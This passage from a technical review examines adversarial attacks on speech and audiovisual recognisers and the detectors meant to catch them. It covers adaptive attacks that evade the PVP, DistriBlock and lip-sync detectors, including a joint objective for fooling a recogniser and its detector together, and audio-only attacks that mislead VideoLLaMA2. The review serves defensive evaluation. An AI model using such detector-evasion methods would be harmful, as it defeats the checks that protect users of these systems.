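If two formats give "place red at b 7 now" and the third gives "place red at p 7 now", the three pairs have WERs of 0%, 17% and 17%, and the score is 11%. Genuine recordings nearly always scored close to zero. The table gives the AUROC for 200 attacked and 200 genuine English recordings, with the range over the three training formats. Noise flooding, an older detector, measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript. An attacked recording usually needs less noise.

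| Recogniser | PVP | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

PVP was about as good as DistriBlock on the recurrent models but clearly worse on the Transformer and Whisper. It takes 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 for noise flooding, and works on one- and two-word recordings, where the temporal-dependency test failed. PVP needs only the transcripts and not the probabilities, which Pizarro and colleagues count as an advantage, but anyone who can switch the precision is usually running the model themselves and can read its probabilities too.

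### Does the combined detector force audible noise?

Pizarro and colleagues combined PVP with DistriBlock's entropy score in two ways. The joint-score version uses the PVP score and the average entropy from one run. The multi-precision version uses the average entropy from each of the three formats. The team then tested all four detectors on the German CTC models, using an adaptive attack that optimised for the target sentence in every format at once for 1,000 iterations. Every attack produced its exact target sentence.

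| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Joint score | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Multi-precision | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

The ordinary attack had a ratio of 19 to 20 dB on the same models. Evading PVP alone therefore required only 1 to 2.4 dB more noise. Evading the multi-precision version required 16 to 20 dB more, or roughly six to nine times the amplitude. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that the combined defence forces the attacker to add noise that people can easily hear.

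The paper reports no listening test, but noise about as strong as the speech would be audible, so the claim holds for the recordings this attack made against the multi-precision version. It is less convincing for the joint-score version, at 8 to 10 dB. That version detects ordinary attacks best, at 0.98, so neither version combines the best detection with the loudest attack noise.

It is much less certain that the attack needed this much noise. An attack gives only an upper limit on the noise needed, and this one had a quarter of the iterations of the ordinary attack for a harder task. In 2023 the adaptive attack against DistriBlock on a German wav2vec model had a ratio of −12.1 dB, while in 2026 the attack on similar models had a ratio of about 15 dB, making the noise some 27 dB quieter. The later attack evaded the detector less completely and the models weren't identical, but the gap shows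 that the measured noise depends strongly on how the attack is set up. A fair comparison would tune the attack separately for each detector until the same share of recordings got through, and then compare the noise.

Audible noise also stops an attack only if someone listens or another check reacts to it. A person next to a voice assistant might notice, but a platform that transcribes uploads has nobody listening. The ordinary noisy speech in the DistriBlock tests had average ratios between −3.7 and 5.3 dB, a range that includes all three results for the multi-precision version. A filter that rejected everything that noisy would therefore also reject people speaking in a loud room.

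## Using audio and video together

An attack that alters only the sound or only the picture leaves an audiovisual recogniser with one intact input, but in most published tests this did not make the model harder to fool. Models with two inputs often failed under such attacks, even though a model that used only the untouched input would have been right much more often.

Special training reduces the damage from attacks, but studies tested it on other tasks, such as recognising events or deciding who is speaking, so we can only infer that it would help with lip-reading. A detector that checks whether the lips match the sound catches many attacks that are not designed to evade it. Its developers tested it on audiovisual speech recognition.

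### What the second signal adds

Recent audiovisual recognisers transcribe noisy speech better than audio-only ones, but it is unclear how much they use the video, as Lin and Harte (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*. They may barely need it for clear speech, since the three audiovisual models that Jain and Harte tested on LRS3 had word error rates of 2% or less with the video removed.

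Ordinary noise masks parts of the speech, and a model can learn to rely more on the lips when that happens. An adversarial perturbation can leave the speech clear to a listener while giving the model strong evidence for the wrong word. The audio then contains no obvious sign that the model should rely on the video instead.

A simple model shows when the picture can still help. Let $m_a$ and $m_v$ be the amounts by which the sound and the picture favour the correct word over its closest rival. Let $d_a$ and $d_v$ be the most that an attacker can subtract from each. If the recogniser adds the two, it stays correct as long as

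$$(m_a-d_a)+(m_v-d_v)>0$$

Suppose $m_a=4$ and $m_v=2$, and the attacker changes only the sound. With $d_a=5$, the total is 1, so the recogniser still gets the word right because of the video, whereas an audio-only model would get it wrong. With $d_a=7$, the total is −1, and the recogniser makes an error that a lip-reading model would have avoided.

Attacking both streams can also make the combination worse than one stream alone. With $d_a=5$ and $d_v=1.5$, the video still favours the correct word by 0.5, but the total is −0.5, which favours the wrong word. Real networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so only testing can show which of these cases is common.

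### Attacks on one stream and on both

Tian and Xu (2021) ran such a test on event recognition in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* Their network identifies an instrument or activity, such as the cello or chopping wood, from six seconds of sound and a single video frame. One part of the network turns the waveform into 512 numbers, a ResNet-18 does the same for the frame, and a final layer classifies the two sets together. Tian and Xu also trained one network on sound alone and another on video frames alone.

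The next table gives accuracy in per cent under MIM, the ten-step attack with momentum that other studies call MI-FGSM. The attack could change each value in each stream by at most 0.06. The three datasets are MIT-MUSIC (104 test videos of 11 instruments), Kinetics-Sounds (3,103 test clips of 27 activities) and AVE (402 test clips of 28 kinds of event).

| Data | Model | Clean | Attack on sound | Attack on picture | Attack on both |
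|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | Joint | 88.5 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| MIT-MUSIC | Sound only | 59.6 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| MIT-MUSIC | Picture only | 81.7 | 81.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Joint | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Sound only | 36.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Picture only | 66.1 | 66.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| AVE | Joint | 70.4 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
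| AVE | Sound only | 29.9 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| AVE | Picture only | 65.2 | 65.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The joint network is the most accurate on clean clips in every dataset. But when the attack changed only the sound, the joint network's accuracy on MIT-MUSIC fell to 20.2%, even though it still received the clean picture. The picture-only network, using the same picture, stayed at 81.7%.

This comparison is a little unfair to the joint network, because a defender doesn't usually know which stream an attacker will choose. The picture-only network loses most of its accuracy if the attack changes the picture. The joint network keeps a little accuracy under an attack on either stream alone.

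When the stronger attack changed both audio and video, the joint network did worse than the video-only network on all three datasets. It also did worse under the weaker FGSM attack on Kinetics-Sounds (8.1% compared with 18.7%) and AVE (8.7% compared with 17.7%), but did better on MIT-MUSIC (15.4% compared with 11.5%), a difference of only four videos. Tian and Xu conclude that combining audio and video can lower robustness, which the results from the stronger attack support more consistently than the FGSM results do.

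Some of the single-stream figures vary within the paper. For MIM on MIT-MUSIC audio, one table gives 20.2% and another gives 6.7%, though either figure would support the same conclusion.

The way the network combines its streams also made a difference. Under FGSM on both streams of MIT-MUSIC, a network that joined the two sets of features end to end kept 15.4% accuracy, while one that added them kept 3.8%. With $\mathbf{f}_a$ and $\mathbf{f}_v$ as the features for sound and picture, the final layers compute

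$$W_a\mathbf{f}_a+W_v\mathbf{f}_v\qquad\text{and}\qquad W(\mathbf{f}_a+\mathbf{f}_v)$$

Adding the features is therefore the same as joining them and forcing both sets of weights to be equal. Tian and Xu suspect that mixing the streams more before the final layer weakens the network. Their other three designs fit this pattern, but the gap between joining and adding is only 12 of the 104 test videos.

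### Training the two streams to differ

Tian and Xu's defence changes the training loss and then cleans up the features. The extra loss term is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features for the same clip:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\mathbf{f}_a\cdot\mathbf{f}_v}{\|\mathbf{f}_a\|_2\|\mathbf{f}_v\|_2}$$

Minimising it pushes the audio and visual features apart. Tian and Xu reason that this keeps what is distinctive about each stream, while the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ pulls clips of the same class into tight groups within each stream. An attacker then has to move a clip's features further to reach another class.

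For the clean-up, they store features from clean training clips as the columns of a matrix $M$, one matrix per stream. Given a possibly attacked feature vector $\mathbf{f}$, the system looks for a weighted combination of a few stored vectors that comes close to it:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\;\|\mathbf{f}-M\boldsymbol{\alpha}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k|\alpha_k|$$

The second term makes most of the weights zero. The classifier receives the average of $\mathbf{f}$ and the reconstruction $M\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, because Tian and Xu found that this worked better than the reconstruction alone.

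The defence helps much more when one stream stays clean. When MIM attacked only the audio, the defence raised accuracy from 20.2% to 64.4% on MIT-MUSIC and from 11.2% to 44.7% on Kinetics-Sounds. When MIM attacked both streams, it raised accuracy from zero to 18.3% on MIT-MUSIC and from 0.3% to 10.0% on Kinetics-Sounds. Accuracy on clean clips hardly changed. Defended accuracy on MIT-MUSIC was much higher, at 42.3%, when FGSM attacked both streams, which again shows that a single-step test can overstate robustness.

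A network can also get a higher average accuracy across such attacks by ignoring one of its inputs. Tian and Xu compared their method with PCL, a defence designed for images. On Kinetics-Sounds, PCL had 20.0% accuracy under MIM on both streams, twice that of their own method. But its accuracy fell only from 64.5% on clean clips to 63.0% under an attack on the sound, so the network had almost stopped using the sound.

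To penalise this shortcut, they add clean accuracy to the average accuracy under the three attacks and measure how much the sum improves. This discourages the shortcut but doesn't rule it out, and PCL still scored higher than their defence on Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, with a gain of 19.4 points compared with 15.5. An audiovisual transcriber that took the same shortcut by ignoring the lips would resist every attack on the video, but would lose the help lips give in noisy places. Reporting accuracy with each stream removed would reveal the shortcut.

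### The interaction loss

*Push-Pull* studies active-speaker detection, the task of determining from a video of a face and a soundtrack whether that person is speaking. The researchers attacked TalkNet, which uses attention to let the audio and visual features influence each other before a final layer makes the decision. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is 100% if the model scores every speaker above every non-speaker and about 50% for random ranking on an evenly split test set.

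TalkNet depended mostly on the face. At the largest budget, PGD on the audio lowered mAP only from 100% to 99%, while PGD on the video lowered it to 77% and PGD on both lowered it to 65.2%. Perturbing the audio therefore strengthened the attack on the video, even though it had almost no effect alone.

The perturbation budget for the video frames was only 0.5, which makes sense only if brightness runs from 0 to 255. A budget of half a grey level would explain why five volunteers couldn't tell the attacked clips from the originals. With a budget this small, saving the attacked video with ordinary 8-bit values could round away much of the perturbation.

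The study proposes four loss terms and finds that two of them work best together. With $\mathbf{c}_a^{s}$ and $\mathbf{c}_a^{n}$ as the average sound features for speaking and non-speaking frames, and $\mathbf{c}_v^{s}$ and $\mathbf{c}_v^{n}$ as the same averages for the picture, they are

$$L_1=\cos(\mathbf{c}_a^{s},\mathbf{c}_a^{n})+\cos(\mathbf{c}_v^{s},\mathbf{c}_v^{n})$$

$$L_4=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in\text{speaking}}\|\mathbf{e}_{v,i}-\mathbf{e}_{a,i}\|_2+\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in\text{silent}}\|\mathbf{e}_{v,i}-\mathbf{e}_{a,i}\|_2$$

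where $\mathbf{e}_{a,i}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{v,i}$ are the features for frame $i$. Minimising $L_1$ pushes speaking and non-speaking frames apart within each stream. Minimising $L_4$ pulls the sound and picture features of the same frame together. Both terms have a weight of 0.1 in the full loss. The other two terms pull each frame's features towards the average for its class ($L_2$) and align the class averages of the two streams ($L_3$).

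| Training | mAP, all clean clips | mAP, PGD on both streams |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.58% | 47.79% |
| Adversarial training, best of three versions | 92.15% | 60.01% |
| $L_1$ only | 92.09% | 80.98% |
| $L_2$ only | 92.05% | 88.93% |
| $L_4$ only | 91.28% | 78.72% |
| $L_1$ and $L_2$ | 92.46% | 64.11% |
| $L_1$ and $L_3$ | 92.20% | 49.27% |
| $L_1$ and $L_4$ | 91.81% | 93.15% |
| $L_1$, $L_4$ and adversarial training on MIM | 91.70% | 99.97% |

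The interaction loss scores 93.15% and adversarial training scores 60.01%, a difference of 33.14 percentage points. Scores under attack can exceed clean scores because the two were measured on different clips. The researchers attacked only clips that every model in the comparison got right without a perturbation.

The size of the gain is somewhat doubtful. $L_1$ and $L_2$ each raise mAP under attack above 80% when used alone, but using them together gives 64.11%. Adding $L_3$ to $L_1$ removes nearly all the benefit. If the terms worked only by separating the classes, combining them shouldn't hurt this much. Either the results vary a lot between training runs, or the attack fails on some of the models for reasons other than robustness.

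A transferred attack could help distinguish these explanations. The study tested transferred attacks only on the undefended TalkNet, where they had almost no effect, and used white-box attacks on every defended model. The adversarial training may also be a weak baseline, since the paper describes it as adding attacked clips to the training set, possibly without generating new perturbations throughout training.

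The two defences also treat the features for sound and picture in opposite ways. Tian and Xu push them apart, which worked better overall in their tests than pulling them together, but the best version in *Push-Pull* pulls them together. The tasks may explain the difference. Active-speaker detection depends almost entirely on whether a face and a voice belong together, whereas a picture of a cello and the sound of one give separate evidence for the same answer. Audiovisual speech recognition combines both situations, because the lips must match the sound but can also distinguish words that sound alike in noise. Neither study shows which approach would suit it.

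### Attacks built for two streams

Most of these tests used attacks designed for single images. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, designed two for audiovisual models and tested them on event classification with Kinetics-Sounds. The combined attack maximises

$$J-\lambda_1L_{\text{time}}-\lambda_2L_{\text{match}}$$

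Here $J$ is the loss on the correct label. $L_{\text{time}}$ measures how much the average feature value changes over time in each stream, and $L_{\text{match}}$ is the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features. Subtracting $L_{\text{time}}$ steers the perturbation towards features that persist throughout the clip. Subtracting $L_{\text{match}}$ makes the sound and picture features less similar.

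Zhang and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed on one model could fool others. They trained eight models with different audio networks, visual networks and ways of combining them. The combined attack fooled the eight models in 95.2% of attempts on average, counting attempts on the model used to compute it. When they computed the attack on seven models together and tried it on the remaining one, it succeeded every time. An attacker without a model's weights may therefore still succeed, at least when the models do the same task and were trained on the same dataset.

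They also tested 100 such clips on VideoLLaMA2, a language model that accepts sound and video, and asked it to name the main object making the sound. It got 74 wrong, compared with 41 for the best earlier attack. VideoLLaMA2 probably makes some mistakes on clean clips too, so the difference between the attacks is more informative than the total of 74.

Their defence uses the min-max objective of adversarial training but needs less computation. It divides each clip into segments, samples some frames from each one, computes a perturbation that works across the sampled frames, and copies it to the rest of the segment. If it samples a fifth of the frames, each attack step processes a fifth as much video and sound. The training also gets harder in cycles, raising the sampling ratio, the number of attack steps and the share of the combining layer that it switches off at random before returning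 to easier settings.

Zhang and colleagues then ran their strongest attack with full access to the defended models. Models trained with their method were, on average, 2.28 percentage points more robust than those trained with the runner-up, an adversarial training method with a certified guarantee. The adversarially trained models as a group did 10.9 points better than the others, including those using Tian and Xu's defence.

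The 10.9-point gap is better evidence than the 2.28-point gap. Zhang and colleagues trained their own models on the same kind of attack that they used in the test, while the runner-up was trained on a different kind, so we would expect a small lead even if the two methods were equally good in general. They also report that iterative FGSM didn't always beat single-step FGSM, even with white-box access, so some of the baseline attacks probably needed better settings.

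For speech, training with one perturbation copied across neighbouring frames may not prepare a lip-reading model for attacks that change each frame differently. The copied perturbation changes neighbouring frames in nearly the same way, so it may hardly alter the movement between them, which the model depends on.

### When only the sound is under attack

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether an intact video protects models that answer written questions about a clip. They altered only the sound, using the same perturbation for every clip. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, their strongest attack turned 96.03% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers into wrong ones, reducing the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

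Six attacks targeted different parts of the model, and a seventh combined them all. The signal-to-noise ratio in the next table is scale-invariant, so making the recording louder or quieter doesn't count as noise. Below 0 dB, the noise is stronger than the original sound.

| Aim of the attack on VideoLLaMA2 | Correct answers made wrong | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less probable | 10.27% | −11.48 dB |
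| Change the output of the sound encoder | 89.12% | −1.77 dB |
| Reduce attention to the picture | 18.72% | −1.02 dB |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.21% | 0.33 dB |
| Randomise attention | 17.24% | 0.05 dB |
| Change the internal signals | 15.13% | 0.56 dB |
| All six | 96.03% | −6.23 dB |

At −6.23 dB, the noise has about twice the amplitude of the original sound, so the attack behind the main result is far from imperceptible. Hussain and colleagues emphasise that attacks can also succeed with low distortion and a signal-to-noise ratio above 0 dB. The most successful of the three attacks above 0 dB changed 56% of the correct answers, but its noise was still almost as strong as the sound.

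Loudness doesn't explain the failures. The attack on the answer's probability was the loudest, with nearly four times the amplitude of the original sound, yet it changed only about 10% of the answers. The attack on the sound encoder was almost 10 dB quieter and changed 89%. It seems that VideoLLaMA2 can often answer without usable sound, presumably from the picture and the question, but doesn't use the picture instead when the sound is misleading. Tian and Xu found the same weakness in a much smaller network.

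The perturbations were quite specialised. The combined attack, computed on AVQA, changed only 13.8% of correct answers on a set of questions about musical performances. Hussain and colleagues report success rates on other models only for the attack on the answer's probability. Its rate fell from 10.27% on VideoLLaMA2 to 4.61% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni. That attack was already the weakest on AVQA, so these results don't show much about how well a strong one would transfer. The perturbation aimed at the sound encoder also affected the two Qwen models' encoders less than VideoLLaMA2's.

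Hussain and colleagues also tested the same perturbations on Whisper, without computing new ones for it. The two attacks that distorted the sound most succeeded on more than 97% of clips, while those that distorted it little rarely succeeded. The researchers conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion. This may hold for noise computed on another model, but Olivier and Raj made Whisper output a chosen sentence using far quieter noise computed on Whisper itself.

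The version of *SoundBreak* published in July 2026 adds a fourth model and simulated room echoes, and reports that the attacks remained effective. The study suggests a possible defence, which is to check whether sound and picture are consistent, but didn't test such a check.

### Checking whether the lips match the sound

Ma, Petridis and Pantic had already built such a check for audiovisual speech recognition in 2019. It uses a synchronisation network, a separate model that learns whether a short clip of mouth video and a short clip of sound belong together. The network turns each clip into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching clips close together and moves those of mismatched clips apart.

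To score a clip, the network compares the video with the sound at several time shifts. Real speech should give a small distance at the correct shift and larger ones elsewhere. A common confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest:

$$S=\operatorname{median}_k D_k-\min_k D_k$$

where $D_k$ is the distance at shift $k$. In an invented example with seven shifts, a genuine clip has distances of 12, 13, 12, 6, 13, 12 and 14. The median is 12 and the minimum is 6, so the score is 6. If a perturbation raises the distance at the correct shift from 6 to 10, the score falls to 2. The detector flags clips whose score is below a chosen threshold.

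Ma and colleagues expected adversarial noise to weaken the correlation between sound and picture. But the attack is computed only to fool the recogniser, so any effect on the synchronisation network is incidental, and a small perturbation might leave the network's score almost unchanged.

The detector was tested against attacks on LRW words and GRID sentences. On LRW, BIM lowered the recogniser's accuracy from 97.20% to about zero, and the detector's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.90. An AUROC of 0.77 means it would rate a randomly chosen genuine clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacked one 23% of the time. On GRID, the targeted attacks made the recogniser output the exact target sentence in 2% to 77% of cases, depending on how much they could change the sound and the picture.

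The detector therefore catches many attacks that destroy the recogniser's accuracy, but it is unreliable on single words, which leave little speech to compare. The 2% on GRID also shows that a very small budget can prevent most exact targeted attacks without a detector.

A synchronisation check can't protect a lip-reading model that receives silent video. When there is sound, genuine clips can also fail the check, because dubbed speech doesn't match the lips and a poor video connection can delay the sound or the picture. An evaluator should include such clips among the genuine ones, because testing only on well-synchronised broadcasts would underestimate the false alarm rate.

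### Attacking the recogniser and the detector together

An attacker who knows about the synchronisation check can include it in the optimisation. Let $\mathbf{x}'$ be the altered sound and video, $z$ the attacker's text and $\tau$ the detector's threshold. The attacker then minimises

$$J\big(f(\mathbf{x}'),z\big)+c\,\max\{\tau-S(\mathbf{x}'),0\}$$

The second term is positive only while the detector would flag the clip, and $c$ sets its weight. The synchronisation network is differentiable, like the recogniser, so it should not mask the gradient.

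Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021), in *DARE*, attacked an audiovisual speech recogniser and the detection network together, which is the right way to test a synchronisation check. Ma and colleagues attacked only the recogniser, so their AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90 shouldn't be taken as the detector's score against an attacker who knows the detector is there.

How much protection remains depends on how much more the attacker must change the sound and picture to evade the check. In the audio-only case, Tramèr and colleagues evaded the temporal-dependency detector with noise only about 12% larger in amplitude. The synchronisation check could require a larger or smaller increase. An attacker who controls both streams can adjust each to match the other, while one who controls only the sound has to match it to lips they can't change.

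That limitation suggests a different check for attacks on the sound alone. The system could transcribe the sound and the silent video separately and flag a clip when the two transcripts disagree. An attacker who makes the audio recogniser output "open the door" would then also need the lips to appear to say it. However, lip-readers make too many mistakes for this to work well. The best model in the first section has a word error rate of 34.3% on clean WildVSR video, so it would disagree with a perfect audio transcript on about a third of the words. The check would have to tolerate that much disagreement, so an attacker could still change a single important word. It might work better for a small set of commands that look clearly different on the lips.

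### How often an alarm is right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. A service receives 100,000 clips a day, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. The detector catches 9 of the 10 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 99,990 genuine clips. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.1\times0.9999}\approx0.0009$$

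or about one alarm in 1,100.

These rates are better than expected from the LRW results. If the scores of attacked and genuine clips follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 70% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and one with an AUROC of 0.77 catches about 41% at the same rate.

At a 90% catch rate, half of the detector's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than about one genuine clip in 11,000. Testing that would take at least tens of thousands of genuine clips, far more than most detection studies use.

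The same detector would be much more useful where attacks are common. If one clip in ten were an attack, as might happen among recordings already in dispute, half of the clips it flagged would be attacks. A forensic examiner could then reasonably look closely at every flagged clip.

A public service would have to decide how to handle flagged clips. Rejecting them all would cut attacks from one in 10,000 accepted clips to about one in 90,000, but it would also turn away a tenth of genuine clips. Sending flagged clips to a slower automatic check would inconvenience fewer people, if the second check doesn't fail on the same attacks.
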